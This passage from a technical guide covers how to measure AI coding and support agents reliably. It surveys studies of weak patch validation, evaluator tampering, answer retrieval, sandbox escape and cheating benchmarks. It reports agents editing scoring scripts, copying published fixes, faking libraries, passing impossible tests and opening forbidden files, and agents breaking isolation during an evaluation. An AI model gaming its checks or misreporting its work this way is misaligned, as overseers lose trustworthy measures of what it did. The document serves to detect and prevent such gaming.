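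In April 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 flaws in real C and C++ programs, each with a verified human fix. Meta tested a simple repair tool with several language models on the 113 flaws whose cause lay in a single function. The tool kept revising its patch, within a limit, until the program compiled and no longer crashed on the input saved from the original crash. It met both conditions for about 60% of the flaws with every model.

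Meta then applied two checks that the tool had not used. First it fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes to look for other crashes. Then it used differential testing, in which it ran a version with the model's patch and a version with the human fix on the same inputs and compared the values of their variables after the patched code had run. Only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that passed both checks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

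Differential testing could reject good patches, because two correct programs can store different values while running. To check this, security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing. They accepted five. Differential testing had passed all five, along with seven that the experts rejected, so in this sample it was too lenient. Meta describes the results as preliminary, and the models are now old. The large drop is good evidence against the crash check, but the percentages do not describe current agents.

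Many teams also run the project's existing tests before they close a flaw. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 flaws from 20 projects. When the developers fixed a flaw, they also added a test that specified what the program should do with the input that used to crash it. Yu and colleagues ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and made five attempts per flaw. The tools produced 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' added tests.

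One of the flaws was in the `range` function of PHP, a programming language for websites. The function lists the numbers between two values, but it crashed when given the number 9.9 and the text "0". PHP allows this mix of numbers and text, and after the developers' fix the function counted down from 9.9 to 0.9. A repair tool's patch made the function stop with an error message instead, which prevented the crash but still kept programs from using the function in this permitted way.

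Yu and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that passed the added tests and judged that 172 of them merely got around a check in the program and were wrong. Including these raises the share of false passes from 42% to 48% of the 2,952 patches. However, some of the added tests require an exact error message, so they may have rejected a few acceptable patches.

The share of false passes also depends heavily on the flaw. For 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the first checks failed the added tests, while for another 31%, every such patch passed them. A team therefore cannot use the 42% average to correct its own closure rate, because its mix of flaws may be very different.

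### PatchBench

Both of those studies used models from 2025 or earlier. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 213 flaws. Across 11 agents, the patches stopped the original crash in 83.1% of the tasks on average but met all the requirements in only 45.3%. Counting every stopped crash as a success therefore inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

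For each flaw, Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to find more inputs, some that crashed the program because of the same flaw and some that were harmless. A correct patch had to stop all the crashes, produce the same output as a carefully checked reference fix on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. The table shows how many tasks the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, completed as the requirements became stricter, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

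| Requirement | Tasks completed, out of 213 |
|---|---|
| The original crash stops | 207 (97%) |
| Related crashes stop as well | 174 (82%) |
| The program also behaves correctly otherwise | 126 (59%) |
| A person also finds the cause fully fixed | about 117 (55%) |

More patches failed because they changed the program's normal behaviour (48) than because related inputs still crashed it (33). A team that improves its crash testing but never checks normal behaviour would miss the larger group.

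Of the 81 patches that stopped only the original crash or damaged normal behaviour, 41 added a check near where the program crashed without fixing the cause. Other agents made similar mistakes. Buttercup, a specialised repair system, stopped an overflow in a network analysis program by deleting the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

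The crash check also ranked the agents incorrectly. An agent built on GPT-5 stopped the crash in 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 77.9% for the same software with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the Gemini agent met the full requirements slightly more often, in 44.1% of the tasks compared with 42.3%.

The factor of 1.83 probably does not apply to ordinary security work. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so that adding a check where the program crashed would usually not fix them. They also moved the flaws into newer, altered versions of the programs. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorized some of those fixes.

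### Complete fixes in the 1Password study

A repair that blocks most ways to exploit a flaw may still be useless, because an attacker can look for any that remain. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password manager company 1Password, used this stricter standard. The study covered six recently disclosed flaws that required changes in several parts of a program. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced 6,480 patches, and the researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the official fix.

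Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw completely without introducing a new one or wrongly changing how the program worked. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that most of these, 49.3% of all patches, left at least one known way to exploit the flaw without introducing a new flaw.

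More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were still fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous part of the program without making that part safe. For example, one flaw let attackers send text that the program would run as instructions. The models often neutralised particular characters in the text, but different text might get past that filter. A proper fix would replace the component that runs the text with a restricted one. According to 1Password, 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

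The 26.0% depends on several choices in the study. Some of the instructions deliberately included wrong information, to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the flaw. The rate of complete fixes was 31% with carefully checked instructions and 15% with wrong ones. If the 400 excluded attempts counted as failures, the overall rate would be 24.4%. The rate also varied widely among the six flaws, all of which required complex fixes. After publication, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its settings and cost limits may have held the models back. The study is therefore a poor guide to the average security patch, but it shows that most of the repairs were incomplete even with checked instructions.

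### What should count as a closure

A company can let its agent close cases and still measure resolutions properly if the rate depends on evidence from outside the agent. In customer support, a closure can remain provisional until the customer confirms the result or 30 days pass without the customer returning through any channel. In security, another team can test the repaired program on crashing and harmless inputs that the agent has not seen. The agent's "resolved" label then only starts the waiting period or the testing.

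A security flaw marked as fixed can also reappear under a new ticket. In one PatchBench task, Codex enlarged a list just before the point where the program wrote past its end. Other inputs still carried the same wrong values to other lists and crashed the program there. A bug tracker may well record such a crash as a new defect. If the team matches cases only by ticket number, it will count one defect as fixed and another as newly discovered. An engineer has to determine whether the two share a cause. If they do, the team should subtract the closure from the count for the month in which the agent made it.

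Even a lasting resolution doesn't show that the agent was needed. One experienced user in the discussion of Fin's resolutions attributed more than half of the cases to user error or unread documentation. A link to the right help page might have resolved some of those cases just as well. To measure what the agent adds, the company has to handle a random share of cases another way and compare the results.

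Suppose the company randomly sends 800 of 1,000 new customers to the agent and the other 200 to a search of its help pages. Customers in both groups can ask for a person. A case counts as a success if the customer neither needs a person nor returns with the same problem within 30 days. The agent succeeds with 360 of its 800 customers (45%), and the search with 60 of its 200 (30%). The agent therefore adds 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That is about 120 extra resolutions among its 800 customers, a third of the 360 it would otherwise get credit for.

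The comparison is fair only under a few conditions:

- A random draw, made before the agent sees the case, decides who handles it. Cases that the agent has passed to staff are not a suitable comparison group, because they are likely to be harder than average.
- As under the intention-to-treat rule, every case counts in the group that first received it, even if the customer comes back or a person takes over.
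- Both groups use the same measure. "Closed by the agent" and "closed by staff" may follow different rules, while returns within 30 days mean the same in both groups.

The result also depends on what the agent is compared with. Comparing it with a help-page search shows whether it is worth its extra cost, and comparing it with staff shows whether it could do their work. For security flaws, a company could randomly assign some of the less urgent ones to engineers instead of the agent and compare how many from each group reappear within 90 days. Leaving serious flaws open longer for a comparison would be hard to justify.

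### From code written to software used

Resolving a ticket is often only one step towards what the company wants. A bug fix helps customers only once they receive the new version, and more fixes do not necessarily lead to more releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this loss across software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and estimated how their output changed after they adopted AI tools. For developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (recorded changes to code) rose by 180% and the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, but releases (finished versions for users) rose by only 30%.

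This can happen without anyone gaming a measure. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. If an agent produces code faster than people can review it, much of the extra code waits for review. Even if every commit is genuine, a company that counts only commits could report a huge improvement while its customers might notice little.

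The effect on users may be even smaller. In four large online marketplaces for apps and other software, the researchers found a moderate increase in new applications but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. A larger share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

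A company should track at least one result downstream of the agent's task, such as releases for a coding agent or subscription renewals for a support agent. If closures double and the later result barely changes, the closures may be false, the cases may not matter much, or the work may be stuck in a queue. The company has to investigate to find out which. It should also allow for other influences on the later result, such as the effect of prices and competitors on renewals.

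Demirer and colleagues had to compare developers who had chosen for themselves whether to use AI. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption. Adopters may still differ in other ways, for example because they are about to start a big project. A company that runs its own pipeline can avoid this weakness because it decides which cases the agent receives and can assign them at random.

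## Keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach

Held-out tests, payment ledgers and return rates are independent evidence only if the agent cannot change them or find the answers in advance. A good test is worthless if the agent can edit the program that runs it, and it loses much of its value if the agent can find a finished solution and submit it.

Suppose a bank asks an agent to build a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. The bank has set aside 1,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. A script compares the model's predictions with those outcomes and prints the percentage that were correct. An honest attempt gets 820 right, so the script prints 82%.

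The agent could raise this figure by changing the script (evaluator tampering). For example, it could make the script skip the 400 loans the model was least sure about. If the model is right on 558 of the other 600, the script prints 93%. The agent could instead find the file of outcomes and train the model on it (leakage). The model might then get 970 of the 1,000 right, and an unaltered script would print 97%, but the model might be no better at judging next year's applicants.

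If the bank counts the correct predictions itself, it will discover the tampering, because the total is still 820 of 1,000. But the count won't reveal the leakage, because the model did get 970 right.

### Editing the evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested both weaknesses on three machine-learning tasks: judging credit risk, classifying images and labelling the sentiment of sentences. In each run, the agent received a fresh copy of the project, including the scoring script, and proposed edits to improve the model's score. The harness applied the edits, trained the model and ran the script. It also logged which files the training program opened and whether the scoring script had changed.

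The researchers compared the score from the agent's copy of the script with a trusted score. When they locked the evaluator, they calculated the trusted score with a copy of the scoring code that the agent could not edit, and only that score counted. They could also block the training program from reading the held-out data. The table shows how often the score was compromised under each combination of these two protections.

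| Evaluator | Held-out data | Scripted attack | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | Readable | Tampering and leakage both worked | 50% of runs compromised |
| Locked | Readable | Only leakage worked | None |
| Editable | Blocked | Only tampering worked | 50% of runs compromised |
| Locked | Blocked | Neither worked | None |

The scripted attack tried both methods in every run, so it shows what each lock can stop. The ordinary agents were told only to improve the score. They tried to change the evaluator in half of their runs, and the logs show no attempt to read the held-out data. However, the logging could miss files opened by a separate program, so the evidence that no data leaked is weaker than the evidence of tampering.

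This was a small study, with three tasks and two agent designs. Each design ran on two small, old language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, so the 50% is a poor guide to current agents. It may not describe even these agents well, because the rate would also be 50% if one design had edited the scoring script every time and the other never had. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the script as an attempt to tamper, whatever the reason, so the rate does not measure how often an agent set out to cheat.

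The finding that locking works is much more reliable, because it follows from how the lock is built. An agent can't change its score by editing a copy of the script that isn't used for scoring.

### Looking up the answer

Many coding benchmarks use old bugs in public software, so an agent with access to the web or to the project's history can sometimes copy the published fix. Such a pass is gamed even if the fix is correct.

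To measure how often this happens, Cursor, which sells coding agents, audited 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A second model reviewed each problem and transcript without being told whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

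In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history. These percentages come from an auditing model's labels, and Cursor does not report checking those labels by hand.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a sealed harness, with no project history and almost no network access. Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point.

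The drop is much smaller than the 63% might suggest, because an agent that copies a fix may also be able to write one. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have given Opus 4.8 a score of 32% (37% of 87.1%), about 41 points below the 73% it scored in the sealed harness. If it again solved every task it had previously worked out, and again failed the ones it had failed, it solved about three-quarters of the retrieved tasks without looking up the fixes. Rerunning the tasks after closing the loophole therefore gives a much better estimate than relabelling the old runs.

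*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers work at Scale AI, which created the benchmark, and at Reflection AI. An unnamed leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The other 114 amount to 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

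Retrieval can also distort comparisons between models. The table shows Cursor's results for three models, including its own, Composer 2.5. SWE-bench Multilingual is a similar benchmark covering more programming languages.

| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Pro when sealed | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 14.1 points | 91.2% | 82.0% |
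| Claude Opus 4.6 (highest effort) | under 1 point | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On the multilingual benchmark, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the open harness but only 6 in the sealed one. Sealing the harness therefore removed more than half of the apparent progress between the two models. Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in the open harness but 3.6 points lower in the sealed one.

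Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with other sellers of coding agents and recommends benchmarks built on private code, such as its own. But it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study more credible.

Jain concludes that newer models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. The Claude models in the study fit that pattern, but the GPT models showed no such increase and lost only 1.1 to 3.8 points on the multilingual benchmark. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs. They had already repaired many tasks and removed the stored fixes, however, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Cursor also saw more attempts to retrieve answers when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

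### Six protections

The bank, or a company testing a coding agent, can apply the following protections in order. None of them covers every weakness.

1. Score the work in a separate environment. After the agent stops, the harness saves its changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. Anything the agent altered outside the submitted work no longer affects the score. In the original SWE-bench Pro set-up, the tests ran in the environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks there by replacing the program that ran the tests, without changing any of the project's code. Some real agents that could not download a software library made a fake one, and their work passed in their own environment but failed in the fresh copy. The cost is a second environment for every run. Honest work can also fail if it depends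 on something the agent installed but did not submit. The warning sign is a disagreement between the two scores, in which case Dan and colleagues score the work twice more in fresh copies and take the majority result. A fake library inside the submitted work can pass both times, so they also inspect the submissions for signs of one.

2. Restore the original tests. Just before scoring, the harness puts back every test file and removes any the agent added that conflict with the held-out tests. This works even if an agent ignores an instruction not to edit tests. It also protects honest agents. In 44 runs by two models, the agent had edited a file that the held-out tests needed to replace, so the tests could not be installed and the run failed. After Dan and colleagues added the reset, this no longer happened. The cost is a list of exceptions, because some correct solutions have to change test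 data. A missing test is a sign that something went wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives a score of zero if fewer tests run than the task declares, so an agent can't improve its result by stopping a test from running. That rule will occasionally punish an agent for a fault in the harness, so someone should look into these zeros.

3. Fingerprint the scoring files. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. The evaluator records the fingerprints before the run, stores them where the agent cannot write, and compares them again before scoring. This detects tampering but does not prevent it. What protected the score in *RewardHackingAgents* was the external copy of the scoring code. Calculating a fingerprint costs almost nothing, but the evaluator has to cover everything that affects the score, including settings and software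 libraries. A changed fingerprint also needs a person to look at it, because the agent may only have corrected a comment. If the fingerprints match but the agent's score differs from the trusted one, the cause may be a file that nobody fingerprinted.

4. Remove stored solutions and later project history. Programmers' version-control software keeps every past version of a project. If someone builds a benchmark by copying today's project and winding the visible files back to before a fix, the fix is still in the stored history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing that history. No model scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, estimate that such history inflated success rates on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the affected models.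 Installed software can give away information too. In one of Cursor's runs, the environment contained a newer copy of the program with the bug already fixed, and the agent inferred that a solution existed. Removing history takes away a tool that developers use to understand old code, and some tests may need it, so Cursor restores it for scoring. One sign of a leak is a sudden improvement on a single benchmark. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a model in training at Poolside, which develops coding models, gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend but not on other benchmarks. It had been reading the fixes in the history.

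5. Restrict the network to a list of permitted addresses. Blocking known sources of answers isn't enough. When Poolside blocked GitHub, its agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which distribute finished software. Cursor's sealed harness permits only package registries, but a registry may hold a later version of the program that includes the fix. Dan and colleagues permit only the connection to the model itself, and also switch off web-search tools that run outside the agent's environment. The cost is that agents cannot install what they need, which is why some of them made fake libraries. Refused requests in the network log show that an agent tried to get out, and successful requests to unlisted addresses show that the restriction failed. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated, but had found one another through a shared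 package server, attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

6. Recompute the metric from the raw outputs. The agent's system supplies its individual predictions, and the evaluator calculates the score from them with separate code. For the bank, this means counting the 820 correct predictions instead of accepting the 93% printed by the script. In *RewardHackingAgents*, runs with a locked evaluator, which included this calculation, took about 25% to 31% longer. When an agent made no edits, applying both locks added only about 2%. A difference between the reported and recomputed scores is the warning sign, but it does not prove tampering. The scores also differed in 11 of 240 runs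 in which the agent had changed nothing. Recomputing cannot detect a model trained on the answers. To find that, the bank needs loans whose outcomes did not exist when the agent built the model.

A model may also remember a fix from its training data, which none of these protections can prevent. Dan and colleagues note that the public projects and fixes in their benchmark are older than the models they tested. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of their 642 tasks without web access, but some of those solutions may have come from memory. New or private tasks are the best protection against this.

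### When sealing removes tools that real work allows

Developers look things up all the time. If an agent cannot search the web or read a project's history, the evaluation may be a poor guide to how it will perform with those tools. Adams and colleagues, who raise this objection, consider web search a vital capability and do not want to discourage agents from reading the source code of libraries that a project uses. Some tasks also can't be done offline, such as one that requires downloading a video.

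Whether to seal the environment depends on what the evaluator is measuring. To measure the outcome, a company should leave the agent the tools it will have at work, but still protect the tests and recompute the score. To measure the agent's ability, the company also has to remove the answers.

An open harness gives a misleading estimate of future outcomes if the tasks are old public bugs, because those bugs all have published fixes, which most bugs in a company's own software lack. Suppose 10% of a company's bugs have a public fix, and its bugs are otherwise like those in SWE-bench Pro. If Opus 4.8 solves 87.1% of the bugs with a public fix and 73.0% of the rest, its expected success rate is 0.1 × 87.1% + 0.9 × 73.0% = 74.4%. That is much closer to the sealed rate than to the open one, even though the company lets the agent use the web.

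Sealing could also make an agent look worse than it is by cutting it off from ordinary documentation. Cursor's figures don't separate this effect from the loss of copied answers. The small drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that sealing alone does little harm on these tasks, though a stronger model might make better use of documentation. The high scores in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* show that agents can solve these tasks without the web, at least after researchers repaired the faulty ones.

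A compromise is to give the agent only what a developer would have had when the bug appeared. *SWE-Time* (2026) keeps the project's original history up to a cutoff date, so the agent can study earlier changes but not the later fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that if a change broke something that used to work, an older version in that history may already contain the solution. A developer could have used the older version too, so this is a problem only if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can fix the bug without it. The public web is harder to restore to a chosen date, but an evaluator who wants to keep web search can use recent bugs with no published fix.

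Some evaluators leave the tools available and penalise their use afterwards. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids agents to inspect project history. Where the software can't enforce that rule, an otherwise successful run counts as a failure if its transcript contains either of two commands for reading the history. The check is easy to automate, but it also fails runs in which the agent read something harmless and then wrote its own fix. The study also switches off web access, accepting that agents may lose context because some bug reports link to further information.

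If an evaluator allows only some uses of the web, the agent needs to know which ones. Poolside added an instruction not to copy solutions from the web or the project's history, and in early tests agents copied less but did not stop. Adams and colleagues argue that the instruction is still useful because it makes it fair to penalise an agent that copies anyway. Some cases remain unclear even with such an instruction. On one graphics task, an agent found a related program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Programmers normally use solved problems to approach new ones, so the evaluator has to decide before the run whether doing so counts as cheating.

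## Trying to fool the measurement before relying on it

Locked tests and sealed environments prevent the problems that an evaluator has thought of. To find others, the evaluator can run cases with known outcomes and check whether the measurement gives the right verdicts. The verifier is too strict if it rejects known successes, and if it accepts known failures, then f (the share of failures that it accepts) is above zero.

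The probes below are ordered from least to most effort. Each case has to go through the whole measurement, from the harness to the figure on the dashboard, because a sound verifier can still give wrong verdicts if other software calls it at the wrong moment.

### An agent that does nothing

The simplest probe replaces the agent with a short program that stops immediately. Other versions submit an empty answer or report that the task is complete without doing anything. None of these programs needs a language model, so the evaluator can run them on every task. They should fail every task except those where the correct outcome is no change. Any other pass is false, and the evaluator should find out why it happened.

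*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault that this probe exposes. The study used τ-bench, which scores customer service agents by the final state of a database. To work out the correct state, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but never restores the state the agent left. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the first verdict, which is correct, and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each run separately after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

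By then Chen had collected 4,320 runs by four models. Replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The harness had accepted 1,244 of the 1,491 runs that had really failed, which makes f about 83%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had ranked first at 98.0%, lost 33.6 points and fell to third. Testing the harness with a do-nothing agent could have revealed the fault before Chen ran any of the models.

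The do-nothing rate is also a useful baseline when the passes are legitimate. Suppose 30 of an online shop's 200 refund requests arrive after the deadline, and the shop checks only that the payment ledger is correct. An agent that does nothing scores 15%. If a real agent passes 120 of the 200 requests (60%), including the 30 late ones, it has succeeded on 90 of the 170 that required a refund (53%). The shop should publish the do-nothing rate next to the agent's.

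Reviewing a benchmark's design can reveal some faults before anyone runs an agent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for this. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents exploit known software flaws, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%.

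### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

A do-nothing agent does not try to get around the tests. An evaluator can find out whether a real agent does by giving it tasks that it cannot pass without breaking the rules.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of short programming problems), by having a language model change the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a single test expected a wrong result, such as 3 where the description implied 2. In the other, an added test contradicted an existing one. Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, but they could still read and edit the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the description or the instructions.

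The researchers also had to make sure the SWE-bench tasks were impossible. They ran the changed tests on the original human fix and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. If either patch passed, they removed the task, which eliminated 8.8% of the tasks whose tests expected a wrong result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

On SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result, the pass rates in *ImpossibleBench* were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. These are 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also depended on the kind of task, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong result.

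The settings affected pass rates as much as the model did. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks. On the short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

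A company can use this probe to compare settings as well as models. If the pipeline passes fewer impossible tasks once it has a way to ask for help, and solves as many ordinary tasks as before, the company should keep that option.

The evaluator should read what the agent reported about each pass, because the agent may have noticed that a test contradicts the task description, corrected the test and said so. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, point out that impossible tasks can prompt such disclosed repairs, which differ from cheating. If the dashboard counts the run as a success, it is still a false pass, but the verifier needs changing more than the agent does.

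Impossible tasks also need a sealed environment, as AISI's accidentally unsolvable task showed.

### What 6 passes in 50 impossible tasks mean

Suppose a company mixes 50 impossible tasks into 500 ordinary ones without telling the staff who run the pipeline which are which. The pipeline passes 6 of the 50, so f on those tasks is 6 / 50 = 12%.

With so few tasks, the estimate is imprecise. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share p observed in n cases, with z = 1.96:

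(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.12 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 6% to 24%. If f were the same on the ordinary tasks and the pipeline truly failed 200 of them, the verifier would have accepted about 11 to 48 of those failures.

Even zero passes in 50 would leave some doubt, because the interval runs from 0% to 7%. To bring the upper limit down to 2%, the company would need about 190 impossible tasks without a pass. The company should also leave these tasks out of the published success rate. If the pipeline passes 350 of the 500 ordinary tasks, its rate is 70%, but including the impossible ones would lower it to 65% (356 of 550).

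The value of f on ordinary tasks may be quite different, and it could be higher or lower:

- Failures on ordinary tasks include honest near misses, such as a fix that works for most inputs. Weak tests accept many of these, so f could be well above 12% even if the agent never games a test.
- An impossible task keeps failing however good the work is, which gives the agent more reason to look for a way around the tests. On ordinary tasks an agent may give up, or submit a poor attempt that the tests reject. Then f could be lower.
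- A contradiction can reveal that the task is a trap. An agent that recognises it may stop and report the problem, although it would have gamed a less obvious task.
- The 50 tasks may have different tests from the other 500. If all 6 passes came from one project whose tests the agent could edit, they show little about projects with locked tests.

The 12% is therefore good evidence that something needs repair, but the company shouldn't use it to correct the success rate on its ordinary tasks.

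### Planted shortcuts

In real work, an agent is more likely to come across a shortcut than a contradiction. It might find a colleague's finished report, a forgotten answer file or a log that reveals how the scoring works. The evaluator can plant such a shortcut and see whether the agent takes it.

*CheatBench*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents a chance to cheat in nine of its ten categories of task, including software engineering, mathematical research and office work. Each of these tasks makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but contains a clue to material it should not use. For example, an interviewer is assessing the agent's writing, and the clue leads to another candidate's text. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but opening the text does. The tenth category measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion.

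In one task, a manager is testing the agent's skill at designing proteins. After the checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs, the model found a colleague's submissions and wrote that it should not look at or copy them, but its next command opened the file.

The current version of the paper covers nine agents, each running in its developer's own harness. The overall score is the average of the ten category scores.

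| Agent | Overall score | Software engineering | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 55% |

A buyer of a coding agent should look at the software column before the overall score. GPT-6 Sol has one of the higher overall scores but took no shortcuts in the software tasks. Muse Spark has the second-lowest overall score but took shortcuts in half of those tasks.

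Anyone quoting these figures should give the version. When the first results came out in September 2026, Infobae reported a range from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The current range is from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. New models do not explain the whole change. Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 were both in the first release, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, and both now score below the original minimum of 48.2%.

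Cheating rates vary between tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December. In the tracker's reward-hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Astra's low rate could reflect a better model, easier temptations or both, because the test used a different version of Astra and different scenarios from *CheatBench*.

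None of these rates estimates f. *CheatBench* counts attempts to cheat, including unsuccessful ones, and doesn't measure whether a verifier would have accepted the result. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring inflation. It plants a shortcut in the public part of a data set but not in the held-out part, so the gap between an agent's scores on the two parts indicates how much of the reported gain came from the shortcut.

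A company can copy both ideas. It can place an answer file where the pipeline might find it, containing a wrong answer that nobody would reach independently, such as a total of $7,316.42 when the right one is about $5,000. If that number appears in the finished work, the agent copied it, and if the verifier accepts the work, the company has found a false pass. The company should record separately how many runs found the file, opened it, used it and mentioned it in the final report. A run in which the agent never finds the file doesn't test its honesty. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks partly because they discovered fewer of the clues.

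### Planted faults

The evaluator can also plant faults in finished work and check that the verifier detects them. Programmers call this mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a working program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A fault counts as detected if a test that passed on the original fails on the copy. The mutation score is the fraction of planted faults detected.

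In the online shop from the chapter on tests, a mutation tool might change the free-shipping rule from "$50 or more" to "more than $50". All six of the shop's tests, including the held-out ones, would still pass because none has an order that costs exactly $50 after its discount. This surviving fault shows that the shop needs a test with such an order. Some changes make no difference to a program's behaviour, so even excellent tests may not catch 100% of the tool's changes. Someone has to check the surviving changes before treating them as gaps in the tests.

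*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on the code that handles the model's output, for instance by deciding which tool to call. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines but detected only 33.6% of the planted faults. The share detected ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code. The study didn't test benchmarks, but a fault in this code can make a capable agent fail or lose its result before it is scored.

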